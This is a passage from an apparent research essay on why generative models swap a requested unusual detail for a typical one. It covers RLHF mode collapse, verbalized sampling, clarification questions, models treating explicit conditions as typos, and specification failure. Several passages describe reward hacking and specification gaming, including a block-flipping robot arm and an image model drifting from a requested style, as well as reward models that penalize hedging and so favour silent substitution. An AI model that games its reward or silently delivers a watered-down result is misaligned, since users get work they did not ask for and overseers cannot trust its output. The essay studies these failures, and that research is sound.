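The readers compared AI writing with human writing, not a typical answer with a specific one, so the study tests typicality bias only indirectly. The MFA-trained readers also wrote the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may share a taste they learned in their programs. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are also old now. Still, the gap between the two groups of readers is large, and a developer can't close it just by hiring one group of experts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points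 out that as users' prompts become more varied, they are more likely to cover topics that hired raters don't know.

A reward model may fail to reward a requested detail even when the detail is visible. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) found that HPSv3, a reward model for images, scores clean pictures higher than deliberately unpolished photographs even when the prompt specifies the unpolished look.

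### Amplification without biased raters

Training may favor the typical answer even if raters aren't biased toward it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the optimization itself gives too little weight to minority preferences, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Consider first what happens without a KL penalty. If 51 percent of raters prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, the first has a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximizes its average reward will give that answer every time. The penalty prevents this, but it brings in the base model's preferences. When β is 1, the result for two answers is

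trained model's odds = base model's odds × raters' odds

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers apples to oranges by 90 to 10 when people prefer them by only 70 to 30. By this formula, that happens if the base model already favors apples by about 4 to 1. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the base model gives one answer a probability so close to zero that the raters' preferences hardly matter. When they compared random pairs of responses from two small models, the base probabilities were very often close to this extreme, perhaps because the responses differed in length.

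Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one that makes the model's odds match the raters'. The basic version removed the base model's influence entirely, and one of the small models then began to produce near-gibberish. They therefore kept the ordinary penalty for outputs to which the base model assigns very low probability. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 to 41 percent, but it would still put a very rare variant at a disadvantage.

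GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive a more general formula for any two outputs, a and b:

log [π*(a) / π*(b)] = log [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

If the base model gives a and b equal probability, a small difference in reward can make one far more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 makes the output with the higher reward more than 10⁴³ times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the base model's odds don't change, whatever β is, so odds of 9 to 1 for a tropical beach stay at 9 to 1.

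Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. Xiao and colleagues blame the reference model in the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximization of average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. The formula allows both explanations, since a large β gives more weight to the base model's tendencies and a small β gives more weight to small differences in reward.

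For specific requests, the more important disagreement is with the typicality account. Typicality bias favors familiar outputs, but optimization with unbiased raters magnifies any preference they have, including a preference for snow. If raters reliably pick the snowy beach and β is small, the trained model will produce it almost every time. When unbiased raters see no difference between two outputs, training should leave the base model's odds unchanged, whereas typicality bias should shift them toward the more typical output. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by using outputs of similar length that experts consider equally good.

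Both effects can occur at once, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues say the one they describe makes the other worse. Neither effect rewards a detail that raters can't see.

### Narrowing before any comparisons

If preference training were the main cause, outputs should become more typical mostly at that stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, checked this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models that have public versions from each training stage. They had each version write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising the stories were per token. Stories from the Zephyr family were 24.9 percent less surprising than the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and 24.0 percent less surprising after preference training with DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures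 were 9.2 and 7.0 percent. By this measure, the whole change came before preference training. Measured with each family's own final model instead, the stories did become less surprising after DPO, so preference training had some effect on style.

They also had every version judge which of two stories was better. This matters because models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. The trained judges barely differed from the base models in their preference for predictable stories. The estimated increase was less than one percentage point, but with only ten prompts, the test can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. If model judges of this size do introduce typicality bias, post-training doesn't seem to be the cause.

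Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also point to supervised fine-tuning. In their experiments, training on more examples made stories less varied because the examples covered a narrower range than the pretraining data, and the models learned that narrower range.

People also write or choose the example answers, so a defender of the typicality account can plausibly reply that their taste for familiar text may enter there. But that is a different mechanism from the one α measures, and the remedy would be to change the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes fine-tuning four models on real answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents did. With enough examples, all four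 came close to the human level.

Good examples seem to help with specific requests too. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the MFA-trained readers went from preferring the human excerpts for faithfulness to style (odds ratio 0.16) to preferring the AI excerpts (8.16). No rater had to recognize the distinguishing details, because the books already contained them. But this method needs a large body of text by the person or group whose style the user wants, and a small music scene or a forgotten dressmaker may not have left one.

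### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, which they call *verbalized sampling*. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, for example, instead of one joke. A collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but what counts as typical depends on the form of the request. When asked for one joke, the model always gives the same one, but its most typical answer to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied set, which may resemble the range that the base model learned.

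This made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Diversity here means difference in meaning, measured using a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. Human raters also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their ratings rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems.

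Much of this gain may come from requesting several answers rather than from the probabilities. A plain request for five jokes already scored 2.93 with the human raters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, requesting several stories at once made them more varied but did not close the gap between the trained models and the base models.

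Outputs can also become more varied without matching the request any better. If a user asks for a snowy beach, a varied set of tropical beaches still has no snow. Users can increase the variety further by requesting only answers with a probability below, say, 1 percent. But those answers can differ from the typical one in many ways, and only one of those is the difference the user asked for.

*Verbalized Sampling* comes closest to measuring fidelity in an experiment where models play people with particular backgrounds who are asked to donate to charity. With verbalized sampling, the simulated donations were more like those of the real participants. But the similarity was across the group, and a realistic spread of donations doesn't guarantee that any one simulated person is convincing. The models' wording also remained more complex than the participants'.

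Even if verbalized sampling fully restored the base model's probabilities, five independent answers in the beach example would include a snowy beach only 41 percent of the time, because the base model itself favors the tropical beach by 9 to 1. A user who wanted snow could easily spot it when it appeared. A user who requested the 1870s fashion column might get one faithful version among five but choose the one about a graceful sleeve instead.

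## The view that the usual reading of a request is often the right one

A user who picks the column about a graceful sleeve over the one about nainsook may have wanted the graceful sleeve from the start. People write loosely, mistype and misremember, and many who request something specific would be content with the common version. On this third view, a model that returns the typical neighbor is often right, because a cooperative reader weighs the words of a request against what people usually want. Nobody seems to have defended this view in full for generative models, so this section draws the case for it from linguistics, probability and the rules that developers write for their models.

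### What speakers leave out and what they put in

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume speakers are cooperating and interpret them accordingly. One of his rules, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A listener can therefore safely assume that a request for "a beach" means one without snow, because someone who wanted snow would have mentioned it.

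But the same maxim counts against substitution once the user does mention snow, since "snowy" would be unnecessary if any beach would do. People apply this kind of reasoning even to remarks about the obvious. *Large language models fail to derive atypicality inferences in a human-like manner* (Kurch, Ryzhova and Demberg, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 24 short stories, one of them about a journalist named Mary who visits a restaurant. Readers rated how often the character usually does the obvious thing, such as eating there, at an average of 86 out of 100. When someone in the story remarked on it ("She ate there!"), the average fell to 72. Everyone knows that people eat in restaurants, so readers looked for a reason to mention it, and many concluded that Mary usually doesn't eat there.

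Kurch and colleagues gave the same stories to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 3 model, and none of them lowered its ratings significantly. In 29 to 49 percent of their explanations, the models treated the needless remark as confirmation that the character usually does the obvious thing. Newer models may well do better. The human results show that a cooperative reader treats even a redundant detail as a sign of something unusual. A detail like "snowy", which isn't redundant, should count for much more.

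### Weighing the wording against what people want

Slips of the tongue or keyboard complicate this, because sometimes the words really are wrong. Psycholinguists describe how people cope with a *noisy-channel* model, in which the listener receives a possibly garbled message and works backward to what the speaker meant:

p(meaning | words) ∝ p(meaning) × p(words | meaning)

The most likely meaning of a request depends on how often people mean such a thing and how likely someone who meant it would be to write these words, slips included. A request for "a snowy peach with waves" is almost certainly about a beach, because hardly anyone wants a peach with waves and one wrong letter is an easy mistake. "Snowy" is a much less likely slip for "tropical", so the chance of a typing error doesn't justify replacing the snowy beach with a sunny one.

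Bayes' rule applies here too, but the first factor is now how many users want a thing, not how common it is in the training data. These can differ widely, since snowy beaches could be a fairly popular request and still be rare in photo collections. A model that relies on how common things are in the training data will then favor the common reading too strongly.

The best case for the view is a request where the wording is suggestive but the common wish is much more common. Suppose that among people who want old-fashioned fashion writing, those who would be happy with some period flavor outnumber those who want a faithful 1870s column by 50 to 1. Suppose also that the phrase "an American fashion writer in the 1870s" is 40 times as likely to come from someone in the smaller group. These numbers are made up, but they give the rare reading odds of

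(1 / 50) × 40 = 0.8

or a probability of 0.8 / 1.8, which is about 44 percent. The phrase is strong evidence for the rare reading, and yet the common reading is still slightly more likely. A model that wrote the generic column would be playing the odds correctly.

If the user adds "name the fabrics a dressmaker would have bought", and this detail is also 40 times as likely to come from someone who wants the faithful column, the odds become 0.8 × 40 = 32 and the probability rises to 97 percent. Multiplying again is valid only if the second detail is independent evidence. Adding "from the Victorian period" would change very little, since it follows from the date.

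So each added detail should shift the model's interpretation, and a couple of good ones should usually make the intended reading clear. We can therefore test whether a model is interpreting a request or falling back on a default by adding a detail and checking whether the output changes. Mochi did badly on this test with the snowy beach. A model could also do badly because post-training had made it less steerable.

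The most probable reading also isn't always the best one to act on. With a 44 percent chance that the user wants the faithful column, it is still the better choice if disappointing someone who wanted it is more than 1.25 times as bad as disappointing someone who wanted period flavor (0.56 / 0.44, calculated from unrounded values). That may well be the case, because a user who finds the nainsook too much can easily ask for something simpler, while one who gets the graceful sleeve may never find out what is missing.

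### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models should read requests, and both sets of rules support much of this view. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should make a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should also assume that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". This is close to telling the model to favor the typical wish, but OpenAI calls it a default for interpreting *ambiguous* instructions, and a request for "a snowy beach" is not ambiguous.

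OpenAI's document also covers user mistakes, such as leaving out a "not", and says that the model should lean toward asking for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences. However, it also says that the model should typically ignore instructions that don't apply, including any "suspected to be mistaken". Read literally, this would let a model drop an odd detail that it took for an error, at least when doing so wouldn't have serious consequences.

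OpenAI revised the document on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a clarification of how to handle false premises, a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and some smaller changes, but no change to the rules on interpreting requests. The 2025 version already required the model to be explicit when it couldn't carry out an instruction, so a model that couldn't draw snow would have to say so instead of just leaving it out.

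Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering one word could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so changing it would be too liberal. Substitution is a liberal reading in this sense. The model should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

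Askell and Carlsmith also list behavior that would bother a thoughtful senior employee, including helping with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". They are describing excessive caution, but the description also fits the generic fashion column rather well. Both companies want their models to weigh the wording of a request against what the user probably wants, and neither recommends hiding the result. Both also say their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

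### Asking instead of guessing

The two companies also warn against asking too many questions. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the best guess is to be wrong, how much trouble a wrong guess would cause and how much trouble the question would be. Suppose a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a question takes 30 seconds to answer. In the fashion example, the rare reading has a 44 percent chance of being right, so guessing the common one wastes 4.4 minutes on average and the model should ask. After the second detail, guessing the rare reading wastes only about 18 seconds on average, which is less time than the question would take, so the model should not ask.

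A clarifying question also has to be one the user can answer. Most people couldn't answer "Should I use nainsook or cambric?", but nearly anyone could say whether they wanted authentic vocabulary or just some period flavor.

Older models hardly ever asked for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, they nearly always answered. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than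 it looks, because many of the models also called a lot of clear questions ambiguous.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a more recent experiment, removed the thing being asked about from factual questions. Models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7 percent of these questions, and the share answered correctly fell from 59.9 to 31.8 percent. That means the models were right about 48 percent of the time when they did answer. Guessing what the user meant evidently works fairly often, although some of these questions may have been answerable without the missing part.

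Models also differ in how often they ask questions during longer tasks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more often didn't go with a higher success rate. GPT-5.2 completed 3 percent of its sessions successfully and Claude 11 percent, even though GPT-5.2's questions tended to be more specific. The models differ in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence about the value of asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that most models increasingly ask too little as a conversation gets longer.

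Telling a model to ask doesn't solve the problem. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models that were only prompted to ask either did so on every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method instead scores each question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed reference model predict the correct answer:

gain = log p(correct answer | request, reply) − log p(correct answer | request)

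The model gets no reward for a question that yields no useful information. A separate reward, based on whether the request was ambiguous, teaches it when to ask. Another trained system, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and across vague and clear instructions together it correctly decided whether to ask 84 percent of the time. So it seems developers can train models to ask at the right moment if they reward it.

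A quicker option is for the model to state its assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes replies from research agents that do this from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing a problem. A line such as "I've kept the fabric names simple" takes the user a second or two to read and makes the choice visible. If a model had really weighed two readings and found them close, such lines would be expected often.

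### Requests that leave no room for doubt

The view is easiest to test on requests where the user has clearly ruled out the usual reading. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 such problems. It has 84 competition mathematics problems with an added condition that changes the solution, and 80 altered versions of well-known puzzles.

Most of the altered puzzles are trivial for anyone who reads them. In one, the task is to measure three gallons of water with several jugs, one of which holds three gallons. In another, the task is to find the heavier of twelve coins, which are all described as identical. In a variant of Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.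 Another prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, the famous puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Jang and colleagues ran each puzzle 16 times per model. They also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered conditions. The table gives percentages for the four models that can run with or without extended reasoning.

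| Model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Took in the conditions, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68 | 37 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65 | 38 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73 | 53 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66 | 66 | 94 |

Three of the four models did much worse on the puzzles with reasoning. The two Qwen models nearly always recognized the altered conditions but still got most of the puzzles wrong, so they seem to have read the unusual detail and then discarded it while reasoning. In the snowy beach example, by contrast, the detail barely affected the output. Reasoning hurt the Qwen models in the same way on the mathematics problems, but the differences for Claude and Gemini were mostly within the margin of error.

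Defenders of the usual reading can argue that most people who send a near-copy of a famous puzzle probably want the famous puzzle. Jang and colleagues grant that suspecting a user error is "not inherently incorrect". The reasoning that hurts a model on altered problems can also help it on the originals. When the researchers cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short, its accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 51 percent, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 73 to 29 percent.

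Some of the mathematics problems do contain errors. One asks for every x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2, and the reference answer includes x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to the letters a to i, with a to f consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def) / (ghi). The reference solution gives 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4) / (7 × 8 × 9) is 1/84, which is smaller. A third asks for the least possible value of a sum that has none, because one number must be greater than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. These are three of the six printed mathematics samples. A model would have been right to suspect a mistake in any of them, and would have been marked wrong for solving either of the first two correctly.

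The models also all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and ChatGPT no longer offers o4-mini, which got 30 percent of the puzzles right. The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

These replies weaken the mathematics results considerably, but they don't justify treating the denial as a typo. People can easily leave out a "not", as OpenAI's rules anticipate, but they are unlikely to type a whole sentence by accident denying that something is a Tower of Hanoi problem. Suppose that people who send such a puzzle want the standard version a thousand times as often as any other, but that someone who wants a different version is 100,000 times as likely to write the denial. The literal reading is then 100 times as likely as the standard one. A defender could still reasonably say that the model should mention its suspicion and answer both versions. Whether a silent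 guess counts as a failure is a separate dispute.

Jang and colleagues also added a note to Qwen3-32B's response stating that the problem had no typos and that the model had to follow the instructions as given. If the model had ignored conditions only because they looked like typos, it should then have followed them. Across three versions of the note, accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent. Treating conditions as typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but the model still got most of the problems wrong even with the note.

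## The view that substitution is a specification failure

A model asked for a snowy beach can silently produce a sunny one and still do exactly what its training rewarded. The fourth view is that the fault in such cases lies in the training goal.

Engineers call a statement of what a system should do its *specification*. In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues distinguished three levels of specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates them with a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug on time without breaking anything. The *design specification* is the goal the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does.

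For a video model, the ideal specification includes snow whenever the prompt mentions it. The design specification is the training objective, including a reward model if there is one. The revealed specification is what the model actually produces, which for Mochi is often a sunny beach. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines *misspecification* as a designer's mistake that leaves a gap between the ideal and design specifications.

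*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behavior that satisfies the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. It describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead.

A specification can also leave too much open. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently in use. Changing only the random seed can produce such differences. The paper contrasts this with structural failures, where the training data favor the wrong pattern, so all models trained on them should share the defect. For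 example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots.

A developer could use the same contrast to study substitution by training several copies of a model with different random seeds. If every copy leaves out the snow, something in the data or the reward favors the sunny beach. If only some do, training probably allows either beach.

### The user's request and the developer's objective

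Recent papers use "specification" for both the user's prompt and the developer's training objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is referring to the training objective when it attributes misspecified goals largely to under-specification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the user's prompt. It found that models correctly guess unstated requirements 41.1 percent of the time, and that prompts that leave requirements unstated are twice as likely to give worse results when the model or the wording changes.

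Gaps in a request can produce results that look finished but aren't what the user wanted. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks where a constraint was missing or ambiguous. Completion fell by 2.1 percentage points, while compliance with the constraint fell by 73 points. It is hard to blame the agents for all of that drop, since the tasks didn't state the constraint clearly.

A more detailed request can reduce failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), code written from unstructured requests failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests, and code written from detailed ones failed 11.4. Yang and colleagues also found that stating every requirement didn't consistently help, partly because models have a limited ability to follow many instructions at once. Some failures must therefore come from the model or its training.

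### What the score does not distinguish

The best argument for this view is that a model can only learn distinctions from a reward if they affect the score. If a generic fashion column and a faithful one score the same, the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues implies that training won't shift the model toward the faithful one. Better optimization won't help, because the reward doesn't penalize the generic column.

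In the extreme case, the score would not depend on the request at all. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found something close to this in reward models for reasoning problems. Removing the question from the input generally changed their scores less than removing parts of the solution. That may be harmless in mathematics, where a solution often makes the question obvious. But a column about a graceful sleeve doesn't reveal whether the user asked for a Victorian column or one by an American writer in the 1870s.

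The effect can be strong, as when the image reward model HPSv3 scored clean pictures above deliberately unpolished photographs. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request unconventional features such as poor lighting, clashing colors or negative emotions. Image models then made a picture from each original caption and each rewritten one. The table shows how often scoring models chose the picture that fit the rewritten caption better.

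| Scoring model | Trained on human preferences | Chose the better fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5 |
| CLIP | No | 91.3 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1 |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1 |

BLIP and CLIP are small models that only judge whether a picture matches a text, so the captions evidently weren't too hard to understand. A large vision model supplied the correct answers, but it agreed well with human raters. HPSv3 did worse than chance, but it is an extreme case, since PickScore did nearly as well as CLIP.

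Part of the reason may be how HPSv3's developers chose their data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80 percent of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only image pairs on which the annotators agreed with more than 95 percent confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that this throws out the disagreements, where unusual tastes would show up.

Two other papers examined details that prompts leave open. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that reward models trained on human preferences inherit raters' bias toward attractive faces, while two control models without such training did not show this bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimizing images for reward can shift the people in them toward particular demographic groups. Neither paper shows substitution, but the same biases could work against details that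 a user does request.

For text, the closest evidence concerns vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) paired answers to 100 questions about language-processing research, one with a few specific claims and one with many broad ones. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs, and they chose the vague answer much more often than people did. The reward models were therefore more biased than the people, whereas the typicality account attributes the problem to the raters' taste.

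The sleeve sentence is vague in this way, so these reward models might well score it highly. However, they also overvalued unnecessary jargon, and they may treat "nainsook" as jargon. Only a direct test on period writing could show which bias is stronger.

Reward models may also discourage a model from admitting that it has left something out. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) found that adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. A model that said it couldn't draw the snow would probably lose points too, which would encourage it to make the swap silently.

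### Three conditions

Nobody wrote these definitions with substitution in mind, but together they suggest three conditions for calling a substitution a specification failure:

- The request fixed the variant.
- The model could have produced it.
- The training signal did not penalize the swap.

In symbols, the last condition is

r(request, typical neighbor) ≥ r(request, requested variant)

where r is the total score from training. A small penalty is a borderline case, since it may not be enough to overcome the base model's preference for the typical neighbor.

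*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes training an image model, FLUX.2-dev, with a mixture of rewards. One came from a reward model based on about 5 million votes on Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of different models, and others came from checklists of what each prompt required. When a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model kept the style, but the trained one drifted toward photorealism. This is an unusually clear specification failure, because the request was clear, the original model could fulfill it, and the total reward evidently favored the drift or did too little to prevent it. The same drift recurred in an audit of 205 failures. Arena voters still rated the trained model 57 points above the original, so a developer who looked only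 at the ratings would have seen an improvement.

The request for a snowy beach is also clear, and Kang and Zwicker's correction reduced the failures without retraining, so Mochi often had the ability to generate one. But ordinary training on captioned videos does penalize a sunny prediction when the video and its caption are snowy. Such examples are just rare, so unless later training rewarded sunny beaches, skewed data is a better diagnosis than specification failure.

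**A small music scene.** Suppose a user asks what people wore in a local music scene that left almost no trace online, and the model describes a generic punk outfit. The reward model may well have scored a specific answer no higher, but the main reason is that the model doesn't know what people in that scene wore. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) found a similar limit with picture questions that often required knowledge of Korean culture. Making the questions explicit helped in areas such as mathematics and shopping, but in entertainment and natural objects there was still no question that all the models got right. The sleeve sentence would also belong here if the model had never learned the word "nainsook".

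A user who asks for "a Victorian fashion column" and gets the graceful sleeve can't complain that the nainsook is missing, because nothing in the request points to 1871. In the *Wrong with Confidence* experiment, making the questions vague changed 97 answers from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right. Training could teach the model to ask what the user means, but it can't reward the model for following a choice the user never made.

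### Objections

One objection is that "specification failure" can be defined so broadly that it covers every error. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" for "many aspects of the agent development process", including the training environment. Kenton and colleagues count mistakes in the training data, the training process and the designer's plans for unfamiliar situations. By these definitions, the sunny beach is a specification failure after all, because somebody chose the skewed data. The term would then cover both the skewed-data view and the preference-training view, and would be little help to a developer deciding what to fix.

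Even in broad usage, the term has limits. *Safe Machine Learning*, an ICLR conference session description, treats robustness and assurance as separate problems from specification. Limiting the term to what the training signal scores, as the three conditions do, makes it much more useful here. Many researchers use it more broadly, however, and could fairly reply that choosing data is also a way of specifying a goal.

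A more difficult objection is that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its specification is correct, as *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows. A companion article, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), gives an example that resembles substitution. Gopher, a language model, was shown ten worked examples in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns before solving an expression. When it was then given an expression with no unknowns, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" The examples were all correct, but the model followed their usual pattern in a case where it didn't fit.

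Preference training could fail in the same way if it never included rare requests. Ban and colleagues removed prompts about niche named entities, among others, from their training set because the model deteriorated faster when trained on the unfiltered prompts. How the trained model handles a niche request therefore depends on what it learned from more common ones.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations afterward by scoring both the faithful output and the typical one with the reward model. If the faithful output scores clearly higher, the objective was right and the model generalized badly; otherwise, the objective was at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both problems can occur in the same system. The vagueness results suggest that the reward model may itself have generalized badly from sound human ratings. Krakovna and colleagues count that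 as a misspecified reward, which seems right because the main model learns from the reward model, not from the raters.

Critics can also say that a missing ability is not a specification failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly distinguishes a system that acts incompetently in a new situation from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The requirement that the model could have produced the variant accounts for this objection. But preference training might itself destroy an ability, and it would be odd to excuse the training objective in that case. The requirement should therefore apply to the model as it was before that training.

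Guo and colleagues similarly compared the image model Flux Dev with DanceFlux, a version trained further toward popular taste. When prompts asked for angry faces, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for showing the emotion and Flux Dev scored 0.51. For happy faces, DanceFlux scored 0.61 and Flux Dev 0.50. The original model could draw angry faces more reliably, so inability doesn't explain the difference.

Finally, a developer might want what the reward encourages. The ideal specification is by definition what the designer wants, so a company that wants pictures most people like has no gap between its ideal specification and its reward. Guo and colleagues say that the behavior they found is not a technical failure, because the models do what their developers aligned them to do. They object to the goal, arguing that popular taste is a reasonable default but should give way to an explicit request. OpenAI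 and Anthropic have published similar rules for their models, so a silent swap falls short of their stated ideals. For a developer with no such commitment, it may be bad service without being a specification failure. Guo and colleagues add that Google's Nano Banana produces both conventional and unconventional images well, which suggests that developers don't have to choose between the two.

### How substitution differs from specification gaming

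In specification gaming, a system finds a strange solution that scores higher than the intended one. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Finding such a solution takes some search, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that better algorithms are more likely to succeed at it. Substitution usually takes no search, because the typical output is the one the model was already most likely to produce. It can happen even when the reward scores the typical output and the requested one equally.

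Substitution is also harder to notice. Anyone watching the boat can tell that something is wrong, but a video of a tropical beach looks fine. Rudner and Toner consider misspecifications that don't show up in testing more worrying for people who decide how to use these systems.

The two can overlap, however. Ban and colleagues call the drift toward photorealism reward hacking, because the model was exploiting the preference reward. They added a detector that compares the trained model's picture with the original model's for the same prompt. If the trained model has drifted toward photorealism against the user's wishes, the detector cancels any positive preference score. It adds no reward for avoiding the drift, so the model can't raise its score just by satisfying the detector.

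With this detector and a similar one for garbled text, the model beat the original in 63.5 percent of comparisons, about the same as the 64.2 percent it won without them. But 16 percent of its wins were for faithfulness, up from 9 percent. When the researchers gave points for passing the detectors instead, the overall win rate fell to 52.6 percent. Gemini, a Google model, judged these comparisons.

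If the reward doesn't depend on the missing detail, there is no bonus to cancel, and the developer has to add a reward for that detail. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this with a separate list of weighted criteria for each prompt, plus small programs that check things like length. Such lists don't work well on their own. When Ban and colleagues trained only on a faithfulness checklist, the trained model beat the original only 36.6 percent of the time and sometimes dropped the requested style.

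The judge that applies the criteria can also be biased. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found that when the stated criterion conflicted with the judge's own preference, accuracy fell by 26 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may be better at setting their preferences aside. But even an unbiased judge can check only the listed criteria, and a list for "an American fashion writer in the 1870s" will mention nainsook only if its writer knows that the word belongs there.

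## Do models know the historical details they leave out?

A model that leaves nainsook out of an 1870s fashion column may never have learned the word, or may have learned it but not used it. The difference matters to developers because they can't reward a model for using a word it never produces. Historical writing is useful for investigating this because people of the period left plenty of text to compare with.

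### GPT-4o's version of 1914

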